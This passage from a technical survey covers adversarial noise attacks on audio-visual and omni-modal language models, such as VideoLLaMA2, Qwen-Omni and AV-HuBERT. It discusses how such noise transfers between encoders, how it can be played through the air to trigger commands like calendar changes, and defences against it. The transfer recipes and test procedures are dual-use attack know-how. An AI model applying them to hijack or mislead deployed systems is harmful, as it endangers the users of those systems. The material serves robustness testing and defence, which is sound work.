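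A low $\rho$ may mean that the noise did not disturb the second model's encoder, or that the picture made up for the damage. To tell these apart, the tester can repeat the runs with a blank picture, on questions that the sound alone can answer. If transferred noise flips 30 per cent of the answers with the original picture and 60 per cent with a blank one, the noise does disturb the encoder and the picture was protecting the answers. If it flips 30 per cent both times, the picture wasn't helping. AV-HuBERT suits this check because it was trained with modality dropout to work without seeing the lips.

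### The same encoder in both systems

When the attacker has the system's audio encoder, an encoder-space attack is the obvious choice. The nearest evidence is an attack by Hussain and colleagues that succeeded 89.12 per cent of the time on VideoLLaMA2. The attack left the picture and the language model unchanged, but together they did little to offset the damage. Access to the audio encoder alone can therefore be enough for an attack to succeed.

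However, Hussain and colleagues optimised the noise in that experiment on VideoLLaMA2's own copy of the BEATs audio encoder, together with the projection layer that turns the encoder's output into tokens for the language model. They didn't try optimising it on the public release of BEATs. An attacker with only that release doesn't have the projection layer and doesn't know how later training may have changed the encoder.

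The missing projection can matter a good deal. Suppose the encoder's output has two components, and the projection keeps the first unchanged and scales the second to a tenth. The attack moves the clean output from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$, a large change that gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. After the projection, the altered vector is $(0.6,0.08)$, and its similarity to the clean one is 0.99. The language model receives nearly the same token because most of the attack's change was in the component that the projection mostly discards.

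#### Does fine-tuning break the attack?

Evidence on fine-tuning comes from speech recognition. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) study recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0, an audio encoder that learns from unlabelled speech. They compared three copies of one such encoder, pretrained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings and then fine-tuned on 960 hours, 10 hours or one hour of transcribed speech. The targeted attack tries to make the recogniser write a sentence of the attacker's choice. Its success score is one minus the character error rate between the output and that sentence, with negative values set to zero, so 50 per cent means that about half of the characters are right. Two unrelated sentences can score 15 to 20 per cent, so Olivier and colleagues count only scores above 20 as partial successes.

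| Noise made on the copy fine-tuned with | Success on the 960-hour copy | Success on the 10-hour copy | Success on the one-hour copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 hours | 96.4% | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| 10 hours | 64.1% | 99.1% | 81.1% |
| One hour | 53.4% | 72.9% | 99.5% |

(The caption and the header of the original table disagree about which axis holds the model that the noise was made on. The discussion in the text fits the reading used here.)

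Fine-tuning weakens the attack but doesn't stop it, even though the attack targets a specific sentence and is optimised on the recogniser's output instead of the shared encoder. The attack also transfers better between models that share weights than between models that share only the pretraining method. Noise made on the 10-hour copy scored 64 and 81 per cent on the other two copies, but only 13.5 and 5.7 per cent on two larger wav2vec 2.0 models that had their own pretraining. For the one-hour copy, which is a poor recogniser, those two scores were 8.3 and 3.2 per cent, though its noise still worked well on the copies that shared its encoder.

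*From Pretrain to Pain*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, is the counterpart for video. It uses only the published VideoMAE video encoder to attack four systems built on it. The systems find where an action starts and stops in a long video. Three keep the encoder frozen and train a detector on its output. The fourth, AdaTAD, also adapts the encoder, training only a small share of the weights. The attack takes four steps and changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels in total. The table gives mean average precision in per cent on THUMOS14, a set of sports videos.

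| System | Encoder | Clean | Plain encoder attack | Attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.40 | 7.59 | 0.12 |
| TriDet | Frozen | 49.85 | 6.94 | 0.44 |
| DyFaDet | Frozen | 49.85 | 8.29 | 0.29 |
| AdaTAD | Adapted | 53.17 | 21.08 | 4.07 |

Under the plain attack, the frozen systems keep about 15 per cent of their clean precision and AdaTAD keeps 40 per cent. The stronger attack leaves AdaTAD with less than 8 per cent, so the protection adaptation gives against a weak attack may not hold against a stronger one.

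Lu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradients. Let $f_i$ be layer $i$ of the public encoder and $h_i$ the change that fine-tuning made to it. The step that would hurt the fine-tuned system most differs from the step the attacker takes by an amount that depends on

$$\nabla L\cdot\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(\nabla f_i+\nabla h_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i\Big)$$

If the encoder is frozen, every $\nabla h_i$ is zero, so the bracketed term is zero and the only remaining mismatch comes from the newly trained detector. If the encoder is fine-tuned, changes in many layers can add up.

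Their attack reduces the effect of this mismatch by changing the objective. The plain attack moves each frame's vector as far as possible from its clean value. The main addition is a contrastive loss, which the attacker maximises:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot\tilde z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i\cdot\tilde z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the clean vector of frame $i$ and $\tilde z_i$ the altered one. The loss grows when a clean frame resembles the altered versions of other frames more than the altered version of itself. The attack averages this loss with its mirror image, which starts from the altered frames, and adds a term that makes neighbouring altered frames dissimilar. With step-by-step gradient descent as the base method, average precision over the four systems was 10.98 per cent under the plain attack, 9.90 with the neighbour term alone and 3.32 with both the neighbour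 term and the contrastive loss, so most of the drop came from the contrastive loss. That loss isn't specific to video, so a tester could apply it to an audio encoder's sequence of vectors, where it would make each moment of the bark resemble some other moment.

Damage to a frozen or adapted encoder also affects language models built on it. VideoLLaVA uses LanguageBind, one of the joint embedding models discussed earlier, as its encoder. Noise made on LanguageBind alone flipped 42.1 per cent of VideoLLaVA's correct answers, averaged over 20 tasks in the MVBench benchmark, and the plain attack flipped 29.5 per cent. The rates ranged from 20 per cent on questions about changes of state to 79 per cent on fine-grained actions. These models answered from the picture alone, though, so the results don't show whether the noise would still work if the models also received clean sound.

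#### How to run the test

For a system such as VideoLLaMA2, the tester can make three sets of noise with the same budget and number of steps, using the public BEATs release for the first, the system's own copy of BEATs for the second, and that copy plus the projection layer for the third. The tester then runs each set through the full system with the picture intact. The difference in attack success between the first two sets shows how much protection the later training gives, and the difference between the last two shows how much the attacker loses by not having the projection layer. If noise made on the public release works poorly, the tester can fine-tune that release on a few unrelated tasks and optimise one perturbation on all the versions at once, which should favour weaknesses that fine-tuning leaves in place.

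Whisper-Flamingo would be a cleaner test for speech, because the sound goes through Whisper's encoder before the decoder adds the lip video. A tester can create adversarial noise against plain Whisper, add it to recordings, and compare the two models' word error rates on them. Any difference comes from the lip video and the additional training, and running Whisper-Flamingo again with the video blanked out separates the two effects.

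### Only the pretraining method in common

AV-HuBERT has its own weights but learns in much the same way as HuBERT, so adversarial noise made on HuBERT or another self-supervised speech model might carry over to it. The evidence so far comes from transfer between audio-only recognisers.

In their main experiment, Olivier and colleagues optimised noise on 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds. The target for each recording was the transcript of an unrelated sentence of similar length. They limited the noise to 0.015 per sample, about 30 dB below the speech, and optimised it for 10,000 steps using the summed losses of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large. To avoid overfitting to these surrogates, they used a third model, Data2Vec Base, to choose which version of the noise to keep. They then ran the altered recordings through 12 other recognisers, seven of which are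 shown in the table. Targeted success is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, and untargeted success is the word error rate against the real transcript, capped at 100 per cent.

| Recogniser | Data for self-supervised pretraining | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks, 60,000 hours | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 66% | 100% |
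| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 50.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and two other collections | 21.7% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice, read by volunteers | 19.7% | 100% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |

Earlier work had found almost no targeted transfer between older recognisers, even those that differed only in their random starting point. Olivier and colleagues attribute the change to self-supervised pretraining and test this with an ablation on wav2vec 2.0.

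The cleanest comparison in the ablation is between a pretrained recogniser given 10 hours of transcribed speech and one trained on 960 hours without pretraining. Their word error rates are similar, at 11.1 and 11.3 per cent respectively. Noise from two larger pretrained models scored about 43 per cent at the character level on the pretrained recogniser, but 7 and 11 per cent on the one without pretraining. Pretraining therefore makes a model easier to attack at similar accuracy. Noise from models without pretraining scored only 2 to 4 per cent on pretrained ones.

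It is less clear whether pretraining the surrogate helps the attacker, because the 10-hour model was little better than the models without pretraining as a surrogate for other encoders. A good surrogate seems to need both pretraining and accuracy. Shared training data also helps. All the models that scored above 50 per cent in the main experiment had learnt from the same audiobook recordings as the surrogates, while the two that had learnt partly or wholly from other speech scored about 20 per cent.

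The proposed explanation is that models with the same pretraining objective learn more of the same features. A recogniser trained only on transcripts can learn any set of cues that is good enough to spell the words, so two such models may learn different ones. Self-supervised pretraining makes a model predict hidden parts of the input, which requires a much fuller set of features. Olivier and colleagues didn't measure the overlap directly, but they tested a related prediction, that attacks with more precise targets need more overlap and so transfer less. A five-word English target is already very precise, as it is one of about $170{,}000^5\approx10^{26}$ possible sentences. When the target was the correct transcript with only the word "But" added at the start, the attack transferred between small recognisers without pretraining 18 per cent of the time on average, while earlier work had found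 no transfer for full sentences.

Making a recogniser give any wrong answer is much easier than making it output a chosen sentence, as the untargeted column shows. Noise made on self-supervised models caused recognisers without self-supervised pretraining to get 63 to 91 per cent of words wrong. Olivier and colleagues report no control with random noise, but ordinary noise 30 dB below the speech should do very little. AV-HuBERT, running on sound alone, had an error rate of 2.6 per cent with babble a hundred times stronger.

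To make noise transfer, the attacker also has to leave dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network at every step) on in the surrogate. This greatly reduced the attack's loss on other pretrained models. Without dropout, the attack converged faster on the surrogate but lost its effect on the other models. Code written for white-box attacks normally disables dropout, so a tester who reuses it could wrongly conclude that noise doesn't transfer.

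#### A weaker attack with a smaller effect

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, measure transfer between the same two kinds of model and find much less of it. Their attacker works in real time. A generator network hears the first one to four seconds of a sentence, a language model guesses the words that come next, and the network produces three seconds of noise to play over them, 20 dB below the speech. The noise is untargeted. They averaged over 12 combinations of listening time and delay:

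| Noise made on | Error rate on that model | Error rate on the other model | Clean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 21.4% | 11.3% (HuBERT Large) | about 2% |
| HuBERT Large | 19.2% | 8.4% (wav2vec 2.0 Large) | about 2% |

(The averages in the first column of figures are calculated from the 12 published results.) The formula for $\rho$ also works with error rates, with the clean rate of about 2 per cent as the floor and the error rate under noise made on the target model itself as the ceiling. For noise transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT, the ceiling is HuBERT's 19.2 per cent, and $\rho$ is $(11.3-2)/(19.2-2)$, or 0.54. From HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0, it is $(8.4-2)/(21.4-2)$, or 0.33. A single fixed noise made on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's error rate to 8.5 per cent, so most of the transfer doesn't depend on the words being spoken.

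The ceiling in this calculation is low. Xie and colleagues also ran PGD with access to the whole recording, and it raised the error rate on wav2vec 2.0 to between 12 and 17 per cent, mostly less than their own generator achieved. An attacker with that access could use the generator's noise, so PGD can do worse only if its search was too short or got stuck. On what appears to be the same wav2vec 2.0 model, the attack by Olivier and colleagues reached an error rate of at least 100 per cent with a tenth of the noise energy. Part of the gap arises because their noise covered the whole recording and not just three seconds. The 11.3 and 8.4 per cent figures are best treated as minimums.

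The two studies also disagree about which model makes the better surrogate. Xie and colleagues suggest that noise from wav2vec 2.0 transfers better because its contrastive pretraining produces features that are easier to separate. In the ablation by Olivier and colleagues, HuBERT Large was the best surrogate by a wide margin. Noise made on it scored 72 per cent on wav2vec 2.0 Large, while noise made on wav2vec 2.0 Large scored 49 per cent on HuBERT Large. The difference probably depends on the attack as much as on the pretraining, so a tester should use both models together.

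#### From HuBERT to AV-HuBERT

None of these recognisers takes video. Two features of AV-HuBERT should make transferred attacks less likely to work on it than on the audio-only models, even without the video of the lips. It learnt from talking-face videos rather than audiobooks, so it is more like the models that scored about 20 per cent on targeted sentences. It also takes acoustic features computed from the spectrogram, whereas wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform.

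A test would make the noise using the published HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers as surrogates, summing their losses, keeping dropout on and using a third recogniser to decide when to stop. The surrogates must transcribe the clean test recordings well, because weak recognisers made poor surrogates in the ablation. The tester would then run the noise on both the clean-pretrained and noise-trained versions of AV-HuBERT, with sound alone and with sound and lips, at 30 dB and 20 dB. The noise-trained version learnt to follow the lips when a second voice talks over the first, and targeted noise that makes a recogniser transcribe a different sentence creates a similar conflict.

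### Neither weights nor method in common

Xie and colleagues found that adversarial noise made on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT had almost no effect on Whisper. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts, without self-supervised pretraining. Four versions of the attack raised the average error rate of its small version from about 4 per cent to between 4.4 and 4.6 per cent. In the three seconds under attack, the median error rate was zero in every setting. Xie and colleagues conclude that Whisper's architecture is the main reason for this resistance. They suggest that its decoder uses context to override damaged sound, and that it takes a spectrogram as input, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform.

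The conclusion may be too broad, because all four versions came from a generator network or a fixed noise, each made on a single surrogate. The stronger attack by Olivier and colleagues, which optimised each recording separately on two surrogates, made Speech2Text get 63.3 per cent of words wrong. Like Whisper, Speech2Text writes its transcript one token at a time from a spectrogram and had no self-supervised pretraining. Either Whisper's much larger training set protects it, or the generator's noise was too weak to show the effect. The 85 altered recordings are public, so anyone can run them through Whisper, or through the audio input of Qwen3-Omni, in a few minutes.

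#### What SoundBreak's transfer tests measure

Hussain and colleagues tested transfer between omni-modal models, so both the surrogate and the target accepted visual input. They used noise generated with the output objective. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Noise made on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.97 | 5.10 | 1.12 |
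| Qwen3-Omni | 1.80 | 3.80 | 4.40 |

They conclude that the attacks exploit features specific to each model. But noise that fails nine times in ten on its own model is weak evidence about transfer to others, and they report no transfer results for the longer run that reached 93.15 per cent. The figures could equally support nearly complete transfer. Noise made for musical clips flipped about 2 per cent of VideoLLaMA2's answers on ordinary clips. If that baseline also holds for Qwen2.5-Omni, then $\rho$ from VideoLLaMA2 to Qwen2.5-Omni is $(4.61-2)/(5.10-2)$, or 0.84. Neither conclusion is safe, because none of the noise in the table is strong.

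The encoder-space noise was much stronger, but its effect was measured only by the cosine similarity between each encoder's output with the noise and its clean output. PANN is the only audio-only model in the test.

| Encoder that receives the noise | Made on VideoLLaMA2 | Made on Qwen2.5-Omni | Made on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
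| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANN | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Hussain and colleagues describe this as a lack of transfer. They read their table partly along the rows and partly down the columns, but the columns must be the source models because PANN was never a surrogate. On the two Qwen encoders, noise from every source had about the same effect, including noise made on the encoder itself, which is another sign that the attack on those models was weak. With noise made on VideoLLaMA2, the similarity for PANN's output was 0.62, not far from the 0.50 for VideoLLaMA2's own encoder, although the two networks have different architectures. We can't tell how much of this effect is transfer without the similarity for an unoptimised sound.

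The more useful experiment would be to count the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni give when attacked with the encoder noise that succeeded 89 per cent of the time on VideoLLaMA2. The noise already exists, so the test would need no further optimisation.

#### From a system that sees to Whisper

Hussain and colleagues also tested Whisper Large-v2 on LibriSpeech recordings with the VideoLLaMA2 noises added. This tests transfer in the opposite direction, from an audio-visual model to an audio-only one. The last column repeats the noise levels from the previous section.

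| Objective on VideoLLaMA2 | Success on Whisper | Increase in word error rate, in points | Energy of the noise relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 98.20% | 97.2 | 14.1 |
| Encoder output | 97.38% | 95.9 | 1.5 |
| Combined | 66.88% | 49.1 | 4.2 |
| Less attention to video | 17.99% | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Random attention | 11.29% | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| More attention to sound | 9.25% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
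| Hidden states | 7.37% | 3.6 | 0.9 |

They conclude that Whisper responds mainly to how strong the noise is. This is plausible for the output objective, because almost any noise with fourteen times the energy of the speech would ruin a transcript. AV-HuBERT got 97.5 per cent of words wrong from sound alone when ordinary babble was ten times as strong as the speech.

Strength can't explain the other rows. The encoder noise is only about a fifth stronger than the noise that suppresses attention to the video, but it raised the error rate by 96 points, compared with 10. The combined noise has almost three times the energy of the encoder noise but did half the damage. Something in the structure of the encoder noise seems to harm Whisper in particular. This could be true transfer from BEATs to Whisper, or the noise may fall on the frequencies that carry speech. The reversed-noise control would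 not fully separate these explanations, but if reversing the noise greatly reduced the damage, that would point to transfer.

If this is transfer, it is the best sign so far that audio encoders with little in common can share weaknesses. It doesn't show what happens in the other direction. Transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT was uneven in both studies that measured it, and Whisper had no visual input to compensate for the altered audio.

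To test transfer from audio-only models to audio-visual ones, the tester should combine several dissimilar surrogate models. In the transfer study discussed under the baseline, noise made on seven fusion networks at once fooled an eighth every time, although that attack altered both the sound and the picture. An audio-only version could average the encoder-space loss over BEATs, Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and PANN, leaving out any encoder the target system contains, and test the noise on VideoLLaMA2 and Qwen3-Omni with the picture unchanged. Repeating the run with the omitted encoder included would show how much knowing the target's encoder helps the attack.

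### Through the air

An attacker can add noise to a digital file sample by sample, but doesn't have that control when playing noise in a room with a camera and a microphone. Attacking a single stream is most natural in this physical setting, because a loudspeaker changes the sound but not the picture.

What the microphone records is

$$h_s * x_a + h_n * \delta + n$$

where $x_a$ is the original sound, $\delta$ the attacker's noise and $n$ the background. $h_s$ and $h_n$ are room impulse responses, which describe how the room would spread out a single click on its way from each source to the microphone, and $*$ applies that spreading to the whole signal. Because the dog and the loudspeaker stand in different places, their sounds go through different responses.

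Sound travels about 2.1 centimetres in the time between two samples at 16,000 samples per second. A component of the noise at 4,000 hertz has a wavelength of about 8.6 centimetres, so moving the loudspeaker by half of that reverses the component relative to the dog's bark. Noise that depends on an exact fit to the recording will therefore fail in a room. The attacker has to look for noise that works on average over rooms, positions and starting times $d$:

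$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{h_s,\,h_n,\,d,\,n}\Big[L\big(h_s*x_a+h_n*\delta_d+n,\;x_v,\;y\big)\Big]$$

This again uses expectation over transformation, with the room as the source of randomness. It favours a universal perturbation that an attacker can loop. Averaging over rooms could help the attack transfer between models, because it removes solutions that depend on fine detail, but the studies above didn't test this.

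Sadasivan and colleagues played adversarial noises through the air to audio-only models such as Qwen2-Audio and affected other people's use of them. Some targeted noises made the model respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen", or act on an instruction such as changing a calendar event. The same noises could be used to test a system that also sees, if it uses the same audio encoder. The picture may protect such a system less against these attacks than on questions about a barking dog, because a view of the room gives little evidence of whether someone has asked to change the calendar.

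For models that also see, the evidence on attacks played through the air comes from simulations. In the July version of SoundBreak, Hussain and colleagues report that noise added to the sound alone remained effective in simulated rooms. They optimised the noise on the models themselves, so the result does not show that noise made on an audio-only model would also remain effective. Xie and colleagues designed their attack for live speech but leave playback through the air to later work. Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers have left out important parts of the acoustics because physical attacks are hard to study at scale, so they simulate over-the-air attacks on a large scale.

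Tests of transfer through the air should change one thing at a time. The tester can run the noise digitally on the audio-only model, then digitally on the system that also sees, then through simulated rooms on both. If the noise fails only in the last run, the room and the picture together are protecting the system, and a run with the camera covered would show how much of that protection comes from the picture. Any noise that survives is worth testing with a real loudspeaker, in a few positions and at a measured level, because simulated rooms leave out the loudspeaker's distortion and any noise suppression in the device.

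## Hardening a pretrained model against one bad stream

A developer whose pretrained model fails these tests can change the encoder that processes the altered sound, the layer that combines sound with picture, the training of the whole model, or the checks on its answers. Fine-tuning one encoder usually comes first because the rest of the model can stay unchanged.

### Hardening one encoder

*RLBind* does this for LanguageBind. Its first stage borrows FARE, a method developed for image encoders. An inner attack finds the input $z$ that moves the encoder's output furthest from the clean output of the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and training then reduces that distance:

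$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

This stage needs no labels. It keeps the new encoder's outputs close to the old ones, so other components built for the old encoder should still work with it. The second stage uses labels to add the classification loss on clean and altered inputs, plus a penalty when an altered input's similarities to the class captions differ from those of the clean input. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ESC-50 sounds and MSR-VTT videos.

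| Version of LanguageBind | Sounds, clean | Sounds, 2/255 | Sounds, 4/255 | Videos, clean | Videos, 2/255 | Videos, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.75 | 19.45 | 14.25 | 42.74 | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| First stage, trained at 2/255 | 88.25 | 38.50 | 17.25 | 39.60 | 18.49 | 12.43 |
| Both stages, trained at 2/255 | 88.50 | 41.25 | 18.00 | 45.26 | 31.58 | 24.74 |
| First stage, trained at 4/255 | 83.75 | 26.25 | 14.50 | 32.10 | 26.81 | 23.83 |
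| Both stages, trained at 4/255 | 92.50 | 34.25 | 18.00 | 51.58 | 38.95 | 32.63 |

For sound, the defence doubles accuracy at the smaller budget but raises it only from 14.25 to 18 per cent at the larger one. ESC-50's test set has 400 clips, so that rise is 15 clips and could be chance. Against sound attacks at 4/255, training the first stage at 4/255 works less well than training it at 2/255, although it should help most there. The 1,600 training recordings may be too few for the model to learn resistance to the stronger attack.

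The video gains are larger, but they are less certain than they look. The second stage was scored on at most ten clips per class, and its video figures all match a whole number of clips out of 190. The margin of error is about seven points, so the apparent improvement on clean videos may come from the smaller sample.

The only test attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Gradient attacks are the right kind of test for the hardened encoder, because an attacker who has the new weights already knows the whole defence. But one attack isn't enough, and a combination of several might lower its figures.

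*RLBind* scores each stream alone, so it doesn't show what a hardened audio encoder adds when a clean picture is also available. The averaging example from the section on joint embedding models gives some idea. For a given change in the sound's vector, from $a$ to $\tilde a$, the lead of "dog" over "siren" can shrink by at most

$$\|\tilde a-a\|\cdot\|t_{\text{siren}}-t_{\text{dog}}\|$$

The captions there are at right angles, so the second factor is $\sqrt2$. The clean bark favours "dog" by 0.8, so an attack on the sound alone must move the sound's vector by at least $0.8/\sqrt2$, or 0.57. The picture favours "dog" by a further 0.6, which raises the required movement to $1.4/\sqrt2$, or 0.99. A hardened encoder that still fails on its own may therefore withstand the attack in a system that also uses the picture. A tester can check this by attacking the fused system with the original encoder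 and again with the hardened one.

Hardening takes modest compute. *RLBind* trains for one epoch per run, and a full set of experiments takes about three days on eight virtual GPUs. Liao and colleagues hardened UniBind in several ways in under 100 GPU-hours. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In *RLBind*'s image tests, full fine-tuning reached 66.33 per cent accuracy at 2/255, against 56.76 for LoRA.

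Nobody seems to have published a hardened version of CAV-MAE, AV-HuBERT or the audio encoder of an omni-modal model. FARE's first stage should be easy to apply to these models, since it needs only the encoder and unlabelled recordings. Anyone who does this would have to retest every task that uses the encoder, because Kowalczuk and colleagues found that hardening image encoders for classification made them worse at other tasks.

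### A fusion layer that finds the odd one out

Hardening an encoder doesn't help if an attacker can still change its output. Yang, Lin and colleagues leave the encoders unchanged and modify the fusion step so that the model can discard a source that disagrees with the others.

With $k$ sources, they add a small network $o$ that takes all the feature vectors $\mathbf z$ and gives $k+1$ probabilities: one for each source being the altered one, and one for all of them being clean. The fusion layer has $k+1$ branches. Branch $e_i$ combines every source except source $i$, and the last branch combines them all. The output is a weighted sum:

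$$z_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(\mathbf z)_i\; e_i(\mathbf z)$$

If the odd-one-out network assigns a probability near 1 to the sound being bad, nearly all the weight goes to the branch that never receives the sound. In training, Yang, Lin and colleagues attack each source in turn and use the attacked source as the label for this network. They train only this network and the fusion layers on the attacks.

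The table below shows the percentage of actions recognised on EPIC-Kitchens. The last row shows how often the odd-one-out network was right, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

| | All clean | Frames altered | Motion altered | Sound altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best earlier robust fusion | 30.6 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
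| Network trained without the altered source | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Right verdicts | 66.8 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 84.7 |

The model beats earlier methods by 7.8 to 25.2 points across verbs, nouns and actions. When the sound is altered, it comes within 3.5 points of a network that never had the sound, and it does not lose accuracy on clean clips. The model wrongly flags a third of clean clips as altered, but dropping one of three sources lowers accuracy only slightly on those clips.

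The detector accounts for less of the gain on CMU-MOSI, the film-review task. Accuracy with altered sound rose from 56.92 per cent with plain concatenation to 73.18 per cent with the detector. But a version with a random odd-one-out network scored 74.48 per cent under the same attack, although it did worse on clean clips (75.41 against 82.03 per cent). The protection against altered sound on this task therefore seems to come from retraining the fusion layers. On EPIC-Kitchens, the random version scored zero under every attack, so the detector was essential there.

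Yang, Lin and colleagues optimised their attacks through the complete defended model, so the attacker knew the defence. But they used ten steps of PGD, and a longer search might find more successful attacks. None of the models was a large pretrained audio-visual one, though the method should suit such models because it keeps the encoders frozen. For CMU-MOSI, it trains 12.3 million parameters and leaves 253.4 million unchanged. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller, because each attack still needs gradients through the frozen encoders. With three sources and ten steps, this adds 30 passes to every update.

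They also compared the method with adversarial training of the whole network on CMU-MOSI. That network scored 61.23 per cent on clean clips and 74.38 per cent with altered sound. Its worst-case accuracy is at most 61.23 per cent, because an attacker could always leave the sound unchanged. It probably scored higher with altered sound because the noise depends on the correct label, and the network learnt to infer the label from the noise.

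### Why two streams are harder than three

Sound and picture alone can't outvote each other, so a disagreement doesn't show which of them to blame.

Suppose the sound's vector matches a siren and the picture's vector matches a dog. The clip could be of a dog, with the sound attacked, or of a fire engine, with the picture attacked. If both attacks can produce exactly these vectors, any fusion rule gives both clips the same answer and gets one wrong. When the two cases are equally common, no rule can score above 50 per cent on them, however much data it learns from.

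A builder can overcome this limit only with extra information. One source is the threat model. If the attacker has a loudspeaker but no access to the camera, the picture should be trusted more whenever the two conflict. The attack may also leave a trace, because altered features may not resemble those of any natural recording. An odd-one-out network could learn such traces even with two streams, but an attacker who knows about the network can optimise the noise to avoid them.

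Adding a third source helps only if the attacker can't alter it too. In EPIC-Kitchens, frames and motion both come from the camera, so an attacker who can edit the video can alter both. The sound would then disagree with the other two sources, and the defence would discard the only clean one. Yang, Lin and colleagues limit their claims to attacks on one of at least three sources. For a model with one microphone and one camera, a second microphone elsewhere in the room would be a better third source than motion computed from the same video.

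### Training the whole model on attacks

Adversarial training can also adjust the encoders and the fusion together, but attacks on video take a lot of compute. With a ten-step attack, each training update needs about eleven passes through the model instead of one.

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by using the similarity between neighbouring moments of a clip. The method divides the clip into segments, samples some of the frames and sound in each, computes one perturbation from the sample and applies it to the whole segment. If it samples a fifth of the clip, the ten attack steps take roughly as much computation as two full passes, for a total of about three with the training pass. However, the method also makes several transformed copies of each sampled frame, and five copies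 would cancel the saving.

The training also follows a repeating curriculum that, within each cycle, raises the share of input masked, the share of fusion neurons switched off and the number of attack steps. On one network, masking a fifth of the input and switching off a fifth of the neurons improved the defence rate by 3.8 points over plain adversarial training. Varying these shares on a cosine schedule added another 1.4 points.

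The test used eight small fusion networks on Kinetics-Sounds. Methods that train on attacks beat those that don't by 10.9 points, and the new method beat the next best by 2.28 on average. The text reports neither the hardened networks' clean accuracy nor the training time in hours, so a builder can't weigh the 2.28-point gain against them. The attacker had full access to the defended networks, but the new method was trained on the same attack used in the test, which may favour that method over its rivals.

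Those tests altered both streams, so the defence should do at least as well against a single bad stream at the same budget. But joint attacks never leave the network a clean stream to fall back on. A builder who expects only one bad stream should also train on clips with only the sound altered and others with only the picture altered, as Yang, Lin and colleagues do.

#### Cheaper training methods

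Li and colleagues avoid computing attacks in training. Their mixup method blends two clips from different classes, along with their labels:

$$\tilde x_a=\alpha x_a^i+(1-\alpha)x_a^j,\qquad \tilde x_v=\alpha x_v^i+(1-\alpha)x_v^j,\qquad \tilde y=\alpha y^i+(1-\alpha)y^j$$

Here $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The method picks classes whose clips are close together in feature space but whose blends the network often misclassifies. On AudioSet, attacking both streams gave a mean average precision of 0.182 for the ordinary network, 0.199 after adversarial training and 0.234 with mixup. On clean clips, the scores were 0.427, 0.397 and 0.424 respectively. On Kinetics-Sounds, mixup raised accuracy under attack from 5.0 to 15.2 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean clips by one point.

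Li and colleagues conclude that mixup protects as well as adversarial training and takes less computation. But in the same AudioSet table, adversarial training had a slightly higher area under the ROC curve under attack (0.900 against 0.891). Mixup was also among the methods that lost by 10.9 points in the previous study's Kinetics-Sounds experiments. The later Kinetics-Sounds result is easier to believe because mixup minimizes the average loss on blended natural clips, not the worst-case loss.

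Mixup has another weakness against a single bad stream: it blends the sound and the picture in the same proportions, so the two always agree. Blending only the sound and keeping the picture's label would teach the network to follow the picture when the two conflict. This resembles the second-speaker noise in AV-HuBERT's pretraining and would be very easy to try on CAV-MAE.

Tian and Xu train the sound and picture vectors of a clip to be dissimilar, which clusters each stream's vectors more tightly by class. To filter out the attacker's changes, they also rebuild each vector at test time as a combination of a few stored vectors from clean training clips. On the instrument solos, accuracy rose from 51.92 to 73.08 per cent with altered sound and from 45.19 to 53.85 with an altered picture. Altered sound still did harm, since the clean picture alone gives 81.73 per cent. The attack was also a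 weak test because it took only one step.

Their comparison also includes the opposite training rule, pulling a clip's sound and picture vectors together, much as ImageBind and CAV-MAE do in pretraining. With altered sound, this rule reached 52.88 per cent accuracy, one clip out of 104 better than no defence. This evidence is thin, but it does not suggest that alignment alone protects a model. The tests of mixup and dissimilarity training both used task-specific networks, so it is unknown how well either method would protect a large pretrained model.

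### Guarantees

A better attack could defeat any of these defences. Certified methods instead prove that no attack within some limit can change the answer. Most of them rely on randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly damaged copies of the input and returns the most common answer.

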